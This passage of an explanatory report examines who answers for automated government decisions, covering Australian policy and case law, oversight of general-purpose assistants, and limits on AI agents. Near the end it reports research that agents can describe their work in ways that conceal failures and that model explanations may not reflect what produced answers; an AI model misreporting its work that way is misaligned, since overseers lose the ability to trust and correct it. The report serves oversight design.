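On internal review, a senior official compares the payslip with the model's figure, grants the claim and arranges back payment. The caseworker has to explain the decision to her manager, who may retrain her or check more of her work. The agency owes the cleaner an apology as well as the money.

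The official who approved the model has less to answer for. If she tested the caseworkers, she knew they would miss about 40% of wrong recommendations, or 800 a year. She should be able to explain why she accepted that number and what help she arranged for the 800 people affected. If she never asked for a test, she is much more to blame.

Suppose a different claimant earns $650. The law requires an official to consider hardship before refusing a claim, but the agency removed the hardship question from the caseworkers' screen when it introduced the model. The caseworker opens the payslip, confirms the $650 and approves the refusal, as her instructions require, and the claimant loses her flat.

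The official responsible for the use case and the one who approved it should mainly answer for this refusal. They would have to explain why they treated a decision that needs discretion as a comparison of two numbers, and say whether a lawyer had seen the plan. A court would probably set the refusal aside because nobody had considered what the law required. The caseworker may have to say whether she noticed the missing question and reported it. If she reported it, her manager has to say what he did next.

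The court's order would help one claimant, but the same defect affects everyone the agency refused without considering hardship. If one in ten of its 25,000 refusals a year involved possible hardship, the agency would have 2,500 claims to reopen. Reviewing them without the model, at 40 minutes each, would take about 1,670 hours, or a year's work for one caseworker.

Both claimants would receive a letter in a caseworker's name that gives the same reason, income above the limit. A forum that examines only the letter will question a caseworker in both cases.

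### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this misdirected blame a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the nearest human can absorb the blame for an automated system they had little control over, protecting the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A control-room light indicated that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators still received much of the blame.

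Something similar could happen in the benefits agency without anyone intending it. Each of its 20 caseworkers sees about 100 wrong recommendations a year and misses 40 of them, so an ordinary, conscientious caseworker signs 40 wrong decisions a year. If the agency disciplined whoever signed each one, it would punish normal performance and learn nothing about the model.

Her manager can check whether she was unusually careless by planting errors in her cases. A typical caseworker has a 40% chance of missing any one planted error but only about a 0.01% chance of missing ten in a row (0.4^10). The manager could also give the disputed claim to ten of her colleagues under the same conditions. If seven of them also approve the refusal, the fault probably lies in the screen, the training or the time allowed.

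But some reviewers are still to blame, even if we accept Elish's idea. The caseworker who ignored the cleaner's payslip had the time, the evidence and the authority to get the decision right. If the agency had given her only five minutes and not shown her the payslip, much of the blame would belong to the manager who set those conditions.

### When everybody has signed

Blame can also spread so widely that nobody has to answer. Bovens calls this the "problem of many hands", a phrase he takes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. In the benefits agency, the officer who assessed the model might have relied on the technical staff's tests, while the technical staff assumed that a business expert had checked the law. The lawyer might have advised only on privacy, and the board might have approved the model because everybody else had signed. They could all be telling the truth even though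 none of them had decided that a computer could deal with hardship.

Bovens describes several ways to assign responsibility in such cases, each with a drawback. A forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, which is the simplest way to get compensation for claimants, but taxpayers then pay and no official has to change anything. It can hold the person at the top responsible, though she may never have heard of the model. If it blames every member of a committee equally, it also punishes any member who objected. Judging people by what each of them did is the fairest method, but it works only if the committee recorded who advised what and who disagreed.

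The DTA advises spreading roles among several officers, which need not leave a gap in accountability if each duty belongs to one person. It suggests recording, for example, who decided to use the system, who acts on its outputs, who monitors it and who can stop it in an emergency. Its guidance describes this as a way of keeping records, not a new requirement, so an agency could comply without naming anyone who can switch the system off.

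The same official should have the power to stop the system and take the blame for failing to stop it. The attorney Arthur Sidney similarly argues in FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* that somebody must have the power to suspend a system and accept responsibility when things go wrong. A committee can still advise the official.

### Can the last reviewer carry the responsibility?

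Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that a person who reviews outputs at the end of the chain cannot sustain public accountability. By then, other people have chosen the system's goals, data and trade-offs. Many harmful results come from systems that work as their designers intended, so the reviewer deals with the effects of choices they may not be able to see. Santoro calls the belief that such review is enough the "oversight fallacy".

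He imagines a city that uses one AI platform to coordinate traffic, energy, policing and budgets. Investment gradually shifts towards neighbourhoods that already perform well. The platform sends more police to places with many recorded incidents. The police then record more incidents there, which seems to confirm the platform's predictions. A reviewer might find nothing clearly wrong with any single decision. Residents complain to their elected politicians, who may never have discussed the trade-offs that produced these results.

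Santoro distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor data or monitoring, from political ones, such as failing to decide openly how much fairness to give up for efficiency. Under this distinction, the caseworker in the hardship example is the wrong person to question, because removing the hardship question gave up fairness for speed, and nobody had given her that choice.

His remedy is to set "guardrails" before a system goes live. These would limit what it may optimise, which data it may use and when it may act without a person, and would define when somebody must review it or shut it down. This would move much of the work to the environment level. But somebody must still set each limit built into the software, record the reasons for it and be available to answer a court's questions about it.

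Santoro's argument is strongest for systems like the imaginary city's, which adjust many things continuously. He accepts that human review made sense when computers supported separate decisions, and refusing a benefit is still a separate decision. He also counts Allegheny County's child welfare tool among systems that function as a kind of delegated authority, although hotline workers there often noticed when its scores were too low.

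There is a good case for keeping a responsible official in each decision about an individual. A claimant usually wants to know why the agency refused her in particular, and an executive who approved the model two years ago cannot tell her. An official can correct the decision before her rent is due, much sooner than an auditor could. Requiring a signature also limits how fast an agency can repeat a mistake. Robodebt repeated its mistake rapidly after it removed most staff checks. Officials who have to sign absurd results are likely to be among the first to object to them.

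Patricia Sparrow, who leads the advocacy group COTA Australia, makes this case from the claimant's side in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. She wants people to have access to "a real person with authority to review and change" a decision. That authority is essential, because an official who cannot change the result is only there to take the blame. For benefit claims, an agency should keep an official with that authority and also hold the person who approved the model responsible for the conditions in which the official works.

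### The roles in Australian policy

Version 1.1 of Australia's federal AI policy required agencies to appoint accountable officials, but the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials* specified that the policy did not make those officials responsible for individual use cases. Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 December 2025, added a second role, the accountable use case owner. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight*, agencies have 12 months from that date to name an owner for every use case that the policy covers.

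The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* sets out what each role involves. The accountable official answers for how their agency carries out the policy as a whole. The official also tells the DTA about high-risk use cases and how the agency rated them, and responds to the DTA's requests for information. One person, several people or the chair of a committee can hold the role, and the official can come from a business area as well as technology.

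The use case owner registers the use case with the accountable official. The owner also answers for the impact assessment, reviewing it when something important changes, and regular monitoring. If the use case is high-risk, the owner must apply the additional requirements. Under the standard, the owner should keep records that let auditors trace decisions and changes.

In the hardship example, the owner would therefore have to explain the poor assessment, and the approving officer would have to explain why she accepted it. If the agency had never assessed or registered the model, the accountable official would have to explain why.

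The owner's role has weaknesses, because an agency can split it between business and technology staff, and owners can delegate their tasks. The DTA recommends that agencies consider such a split, which gives each side a reason to take part but may also let each blame the other. One department's transparency statement, reproduced by ANU Cybernetics, names both an executive sponsor and a business owner for each use case. This would work well if the department also recorded which of them could withdraw the system.

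Each agency must keep an internal register of its use cases and share it with the DTA every six months. The required entries include the owner's name and email address, both risk ratings and the date of the last assessment. They do not include the names of the approving officer or the person who can stop the system. Adding both names would take an agency little work and would save time in an emergency.

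In Bovens's terms, the standard identifies actors better than it provides a forum with power over them. The DTA can ask questions, but the standard sets no penalty for an owner who never monitors the system. An outside forum such as the national auditor may still examine the agency years later, but only if it chooses to.

Agencies must also appoint a chief AI officer to lead their AI strategy, according to Social Cyber, which questions whether one role can sustain enough focus and capability. If the same person were also the accountable official, the agency's main promoter of AI would have to answer for its risks.

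The policy has a larger gap in its coverage. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025) tells agencies to use the definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Robodebt, the aged care tool and most of Services Australia's automated processes follow fixed rules, so they probably fall outside it. The policy might therefore require a named owner for a model that sorts emails but not for a rule that stops somebody's payment.

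### When is an automated output a "decision"?

It is hard to hold anybody responsible for a decision if, in law, nobody made one. The leading Australian case is the Federal Court's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which concerned a letter that an official produced with a computer template, without AI.

In November 2014, Mr Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million in tax, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, according to HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a Decision is not a Decision?* (2018). He had asked the tax office to waive the interest and agree to a payment arrangement. Harwood Andrews' *Automated processes* explains that an official authorised to decide entered information into a template. In December the office sent Pintarich a letter, but it later said he still owed the interest.

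Two of the three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, offered to accept a lump sum by 30 January 2015 in full settlement, including interest. They still ruled that there had been no decision to waive the interest because, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, they found that the official had not gone through the mental process of reaching that conclusion.

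Justice Kerr dissented. He doubted that judges should require a mental process in every case, because computers can now produce complex decisions without one. He thought a decision should not cease to exist because the official's thoughts differed from the letter. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* adds that he found it artificial to let the tax office treat the letter's payment arrangement as binding but disregard its waiver. An attempt to take the case to the High Court failed, so the majority's ruling stands.

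The majority was reasonably concerned that if every letter bound the government, a typing error could write off a large debt that no official had meant to forgive. But a taxpayer cannot know what the official was thinking, and has to plan his finances around the letter.

The ruling could matter to the invented benefits agency if it were Australian. If a computer sent letters granting claims that no official had considered, the agency might later argue that it never decided to pay. The same reasoning could work against the agency when claims are refused, because if nobody decided a claim, the agency may not have exercised its legal power at all. It could also make refusals harder to challenge, since one of the main federal laws on judicial review applies mainly to "decisions", though there are other routes to a court. Pintarich's case did not settle any of these points, or whether a caseworker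 who approves 50 recommendations at once without reading them has gone through a mental process.

Parliament can avoid part of the problem by legislating to treat a computer's output as the decision of a named office-holder, as Australian social security law does. A claimant then has somebody to challenge, but that office-holder has never seen the claim and has no reasons of their own to give. The DTA advises that agencies generally need express legislative authority to automate a decision under an Act, and should get legal advice first. Huggins (2021) describes a wider disconnection between automated decision-making and Australian administrative law, and considers that neither the gaps nor their solutions have been explored enough.

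### The planned federal framework

A general law could set out when a computer's output counts as a decision and who must answer for it. In July 2023, the royal commission on Robodebt recommended a legal framework for automation. The Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*, and took comments from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. It summarised the responses in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (August 2025).

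Ministers announced the framework again on 20 July 2026 (Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026). The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* puts the Attorney-General in charge of developing it but doesn't give a timetable or say whether officials will be able to override a computer. The announcement promises to "legislate" a duty of care for AI companies but only to "develop" a framework for the government's own agencies. The difference in wording may not mean much, since in December 2025 the DTA had described the planned framework as legislative.

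Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. She said the government had accepted two of the royal commission's recommendations, for a legal framework and a body to monitor automated decisions, but had implemented neither. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she criticises the government for fixing one system at a time after people complain.

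Her bill would, with some exceptions, prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, and it would require human override for high-risk automation. It would also create a public register of systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit them. These details come from a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The audit power would provide a forum for examining rule-based systems as well as AI. But the bill is unlikely to pass without Labor's support.

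Baker McKenzie reports that the House of Representatives appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026. The committee gives members of Parliament another way to press ministers for a timetable.

A narrower change takes effect on 10 December 2026. From then, federal agencies must disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program uses personal information to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people, according to Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026). The rule covers fixed-rule programs as well as AI. In January, iTnews reports, the information commissioner's office published a check of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and only four disclosed that they did so. The new rule will make it easier to find out that a program was involved, but it won't require agencies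 to name an official who can change the result.

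## Does two-level oversight work for general-purpose AI and AI agents?

Most of the systems described so far do one job, such as scoring a referral or recommending a refusal. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, attempts almost anything a user describes in a typed instruction (a prompt). An AI agent carries out a series of actions by itself, such as looking up a record, changing it and sending a letter. People can still oversee these systems at both levels, but it is harder. Officials need much longer to check a page of analysis than a score, and they can approve a tool without knowing what staff will use it for.

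### When checking means redoing the work

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that an agency cannot have people fully review automated analysis and still keep all the time that automation saves. They write about policing but expect the same problem in other public services.

Their argument starts from a division of labour in which a narrow system, built for one task, produces a score with a known error rate, and the official decides whether the score makes sense given facts the system lacks. A general-purpose assistant that summarises a file, by contrast, does the official's own work. She can notice that the summary leaves something out only if she already knows what is in the file, in which case she didn't need the summary, or if she reads the file herself.

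Suppose a caseworker at the invented benefits agency takes 30 minutes to read a medical file and 15 minutes to summarise it. An AI assistant produces the summary in seconds. Reading the whole file and checking the summary against it takes her 35 minutes, which saves 10, while reading only the summary takes three minutes and saves 42. If the agency has promised its finance ministry the 42-minute saving, it can keep that promise only if caseworkers don't read the files.

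The paper is a preprint with no new data, so it relies on reasoning and other people's research. Some of that research found that the explanations models give for their answers often don't reflect what produced the answers. A caseworker therefore can't read the assistant's account of how it read a file instead of reading the file. Relins and Birks also cite experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which techniques that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. They conclude that the quality of the writing may not show whether the output is correct. Those experiments were about political persuasion, so they are weaker evidence about summaries of medical files.

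### Where checking takes less time

Some outputs take far less time to check than to produce. Queensland uses image-recognition AI to look for drivers who are holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt, and a reviewer can usually see within seconds whether a driver is holding a phone. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the system made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 and filtered out 98.7%. A contractor's staff reviewed the remaining 2.7 million, and the state's revenue office checked possible offences again before issuing fines.

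Relins and Birks would accept this example, because the camera system is narrow. But general-purpose assistants also do some tasks that are easy to check. If a caseworker asks one to find a letter about a back payment in a 300-page file, she can open the letter it finds and confirm in a minute that it's the right one, while finding it by hand might take an hour. If the assistant finds nothing, though, she still doesn't know whether the letter exists.

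She can also check a summary faster if the assistant gives a page number for each statement. Suppose the summary of the medical file contains 12 statements, four of which affect the decision, and each takes a minute to check.

| How the caseworker checks | Minutes spent | Minutes saved | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole file | 35 | 10 | Very little |
| Checks all 12 statements | 15 | 30 | Anything the summary omits |
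| Checks the four that affect the decision | 7 | 38 | Omissions, and errors in the other eight |
| Reads only the summary | 3 | 42 | Any error that sounds plausible |

The agency could use the seven-minute check for most claims and have caseworkers read the whole file for a random tenth. The average would be about 10 minutes a claim, which still saves 35 minutes. The sample would show how often the summaries omit something important, though it would not protect claimants whose files were not sampled.

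Relins and Birks object to limiting review to what is consequential, because the stakes of a document depend on who reads it later. An incident summary may be a minor convenience until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to act on a concern about somebody's safety. This is a good reason to require a check when someone uses a document to make a decision, rather than when the document is produced. Whoever relies on a summary to refuse a claim should open the source, even if a colleague generated the summary months earlier for another purpose. The agency would have to label such summaries so that later readers know an assistant produced them and which statements somebody has checked.

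The paper also argues that nobody can measure accuracy properly when outputs are open-ended. It would treat a system as general-purpose even if the model only extracts details from text. That seems too strict for tasks with a definite answer. The benefits agency could test a general-purpose model on 500 payslips with known amounts. If the model misread five, the agency could be 95% confident that the true error rate was between about 0.3% and 2.3%. The agency would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, and the result would not show how well the same model summarises medical evidence.

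The claim that productivity and full review are incompatible holds when an official can verify an analysis only by repeating it. Weighing a family's hardship from a long file is one example, and an agency should not count on saving much time on it.

### One tool with thousands of uses

Ratings and approvals depend on officials knowing what the system is for. Queensland's government built an AI assistant called QChat for its employees, who can use it to draft messages, summarise documents or analyse policy. Between February 2024 and June 2025, it had 18,950 active users and recorded 383,000 conversations. A single risk rating for QChat would have to cover uses as different as drafting a birthday message and summarising a complaint against a nurse.

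New uses also appear without anybody proposing them. Amsterdam's welfare model took years to build, which gave officials time to object. Relins and Birks point out that putting a general-purpose model to another use requires only writing a prompt.

Officials at the benefits agency might approve an assistant to improve the wording of letters. A caseworker then pastes in a medical report to get the details of a letter right. The next month she asks for a summary of the report, and the month after that she asks whether the claimant would suffer hardship without the benefit. Nobody has changed the software, and each request goes only slightly further than the last. But the assistant now contributes to a judgement that the law reserves for an official, and the risk assessment still describes a tool for improving the wording of letters.

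Records of use can reveal this drift if someone checks them. Queensland's transport department had 3,020 active QChat users, who accounted for 72,000 of the conversations. The department that runs QChat gave the transport department a dashboard showing how much staff used the assistant and for what types of conversation. The Queensland Audit Office found that the transport department was not using the dashboard to monitor staff or identify new risks. The transport department also had no governance arrangements for QChat and no central record of its AI systems, and few staff had taken its course on generative AI. The audit covered how the department managed risk, so it does not show whether any conversation led to a bad decision.

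The department agreed to start monitoring. Reading all 72,000 conversations at two minutes each would take 2,400 hours, but reading a random 1% would take 24. If one conversation in a hundred involved a forbidden use, that sample of 720 would probably contain about seven. Staff should know that somebody may read their conversations, and managers should not use the sample to judge individual performance. Otherwise people may move their questions to a private account, where the department can't see them.

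### Unapproved assistants in British councils

Some British council staff already use assistants this way, according to *Fault Lines* by Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026). They interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and other professionals between June and August 2025, paying particular attention to services for children with special educational needs. Participants said that council staff were secretly putting sensitive case notes into public tools such as ChatGPT. One estimated that ChatGPT had significantly more than a thousand council users a month. Another complained that the policy on responsible use was full of jargon and "buried somewhere".

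One participant also described a near miss. A social worker used Copilot to summarise an assessment, read the result and found that it had "called out something completely different". The participant said that if the social worker had not read it, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan.

The story shows that a professional can catch a serious error in a generated summary, but it is second-hand, and nobody counted the summaries that colleagues accepted without noticing a mistake. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and then referrals. Lyu and colleagues describe the findings as illustrative, so the findings cannot show how common secret use or near misses are.

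One of Relins and Birks's main recommendations is that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is enough evidence about how it performs in specific police tasks. Their best argument is that an agency will find it very hard to withdraw a tool once it has spent money on it and staff have come to depend on it. But several of the people interviewed in Britain thought that institutional delay was itself pushing staff towards unsafe tools. If staff don't follow a pause, the agency could be left with the same uses and no records of them.

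For ordinary office work, an agency could promptly provide an approved assistant for a few tasks that are easy to check, block public alternatives on its devices, and allow other tasks only after testing them. Few councils seem to have chosen a complete ban. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2025 Local Government Association consultation in which 3% of responding councils had banned generative AI tools outright on council devices.

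### Approving tasks instead of tools

An agency that approves a general-purpose assistant as a whole approves every task staff might give it. It can instead approve a short list of tasks, each with its own rule for checking. At the benefits agency, the list might allow caseworkers to redraft a letter with the assistant if they read it before sending it, or to search a file if they open whatever the assistant finds. It might allow summaries only with page references, and forbid any question about whether to grant a claim.

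This keeps the use case as the unit that officials rate and approve, and gives staff more useful guidance than a list of principles. Lyu and colleagues recommend simple rules about which data staff may use where, with examples of safe and unsafe use. Relins and Birks would also prefer narrow tools wherever practical and ask for a written reason for choosing a general-purpose one.

A list of permitted uses works only if staff follow it, because the assistant will usually answer a forbidden question about hardship just as it would a permitted one about grammar. For riskier tasks, the agency could provide a separate screen with a fixed prompt and no space for other questions. This would lose some flexibility, but the agency would know exactly what it had approved.

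The list will also go out of date, so the agency should decide beforehand what would trigger a new rating. It could read a sample of 300 conversations a month and reassess the assistant if more than 3% concerned a person's eligibility. If that share rose from 1% to 5%, the sample would contain about 15 such conversations instead of three, which a reviewer would notice. The agency could then stop the new use or assess it properly, rather than first learning of it at a tribunal.

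### Many steps between checks

Agents make oversight harder at the system level because they can take many steps before a person checks their work. Suppose the benefits agency uses an agent to process changes of address. The agent reads the claimant's message, finds the record, updates it, recalculates the housing payment and writes to the claimant, taking 12 steps in all. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, about 11% of jobs will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^12).

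If an official approved every step, at a minute each, the approvals for one job would take 12 minutes, while doing the job by hand takes her 10. She would also have to make 480 approvals to complete 40 jobs in a day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), describes the likely result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

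The paper's larger claim is that overseeing agents wears down the abilities a person needs to oversee them. People who seldom do a task lose the skill to recognise when it has gone wrong, and those who joined after the agent was introduced may never acquire it. Reading the agent's own account of its work is not a reliable substitute for that skill. Some experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, but other research found that agents can report on their work in ways that conceal failures. Developers could unintentionally make this worse by training agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training will favour smooth reports over accurate ones.

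Mitchell and colleagues review existing research and report no new experiment. Much of their evidence concerns programmers or older kinds of automation, or relies on people's descriptions of their own experience. They consider the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions. The difference is real, but it does not show that officials couldn't learn to oversee a routine job such as changing addresses.

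There is very little evidence from government. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) found no study of agents among the papers it reviewed. It also warns against applying chatbot findings to agents, because a person can review each answer from a chatbot, while an agent may act across several systems with no review at each step. Until someone measures how many of an agent's errors officials catch, an agency should not assume that they will catch as many as they do when reviewing single recommendations.

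### Limits set before an agent starts

If people cannot keep up with an agent, they can restrict it in advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) cites researchers who concluded in 2025 that overseeing highly autonomous systems in real time "may be infeasible" and proposed more research on guardrails set before deployment. The paper argues that setting such guardrails still counts as human oversight, because what people decided earlier still reduces the risk while the system runs. Santoro's guardrails for government platforms are based on much the same idea.

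Permissions are the most dependable limit on an AI agent because they don't rely on anyone's attention. An agent that can read wage records and save draft letters, but has no access to the payment system, cannot stop a benefit even if it completely misunderstands its instructions. The agency still has to decide which of the agent's permitted actions must involve a person.

| Action by the agent | Can the agency undo it? | Possible rule |
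|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | Yes, until somebody sends it | The agent acts alone |
| Change an address | Usually, though post may go astray | An official reviews a batch before the changes take effect |
| Send personal records outside the agency | No | An official approves each one |
| Stop a payment | Only partly, because the rent may already be late | An official decides from the documents |

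Mitchell and colleagues recommend both kinds of human check in the table. In a batch review, the agent might prepare 20 address changes and show the old and new addresses side by side. The official would then review two batches a day instead of approving 480 steps. If she also approved each new housing payment separately, she would spend three minutes on each job and still save most of the original 10.

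A person has to approve an irreversible action before the agent takes it, because stopping the agent afterwards may achieve nothing. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks, which restore a system to an earlier state, might not work well for agents. An agency can restore a deleted record from a backup, but it can't take back someone's address once the agent has sent it to a violent former partner. The paper also notes that oversight can be so expensive that it defeats the purpose of using an agent. In that case, the agency should keep the task with its staff or give the agent a smaller part of it.

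Permissions limit which kinds of action an agent can take, but the agent can still carry out a permitted action wrongly. If an agent allowed to send reminders takes two seconds per letter, it could send the wrong one to 1,800 people in an hour. If it had to stop after 50 letters until an official had read a few of them, the same fault would affect 50 people before the check.

Logs let officials reconstruct what happened, but they need to record the agent's actions, such as which file it opened and what it changed, because the agent's summary may be wrong. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal paper, is more hopeful than most of the literature about what such records could achieve. It argues that AI could make government more capable and more accountable by explaining technical material to courts, legislators and the public. It proposes a "Model and System Dossier", an expanded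 official record that auditors could use to examine how an agency uses AI. This would help an auditor who now receives thousands of pages of logs, but if AI summarises those logs, somebody must compare a sample of the summaries with the originals.

### Singapore's trial of agents

In August 2025, three Singapore government agencies and Google launched the AI Agents Sandbox, a controlled trial to learn how agents behave in real-world settings, according to *AI Agents* by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. They tested computer-use agents, which operate software much as a person would.

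The four-month trial covered three main public-sector applications, including quality assurance testing, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks*. The agencies and Google found that agents could bring meaningful efficiency gains, but also found security vulnerabilities and concerns about privacy and data protection. Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026), a law firm's summary of the results published on 20 May, also lists oversight and governance among the risks.

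The trial is a good example of testing before approval, because the agencies could look for weaknesses while safeguards were in place. It is less useful as evidence about everyday supervision, because officials may be more alert in a trial than in routine work and Google has a commercial interest in governments adopting agents.

Singapore is now preparing for much wider use of AI agents. The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) reported in June that the Government Technology Agency was developing a register to track agents' owners and activities. Officials can call the named owner when an agent does something wrong, but this helps only if the owner can switch it off. If each officer had two agents, the register would contain 300,000 entries. No central team could read that many, so the register would need automatic alerts for actions outside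 an agent's permissions, random checks of other actions, and a rule for switching off agents whose owners have changed jobs.
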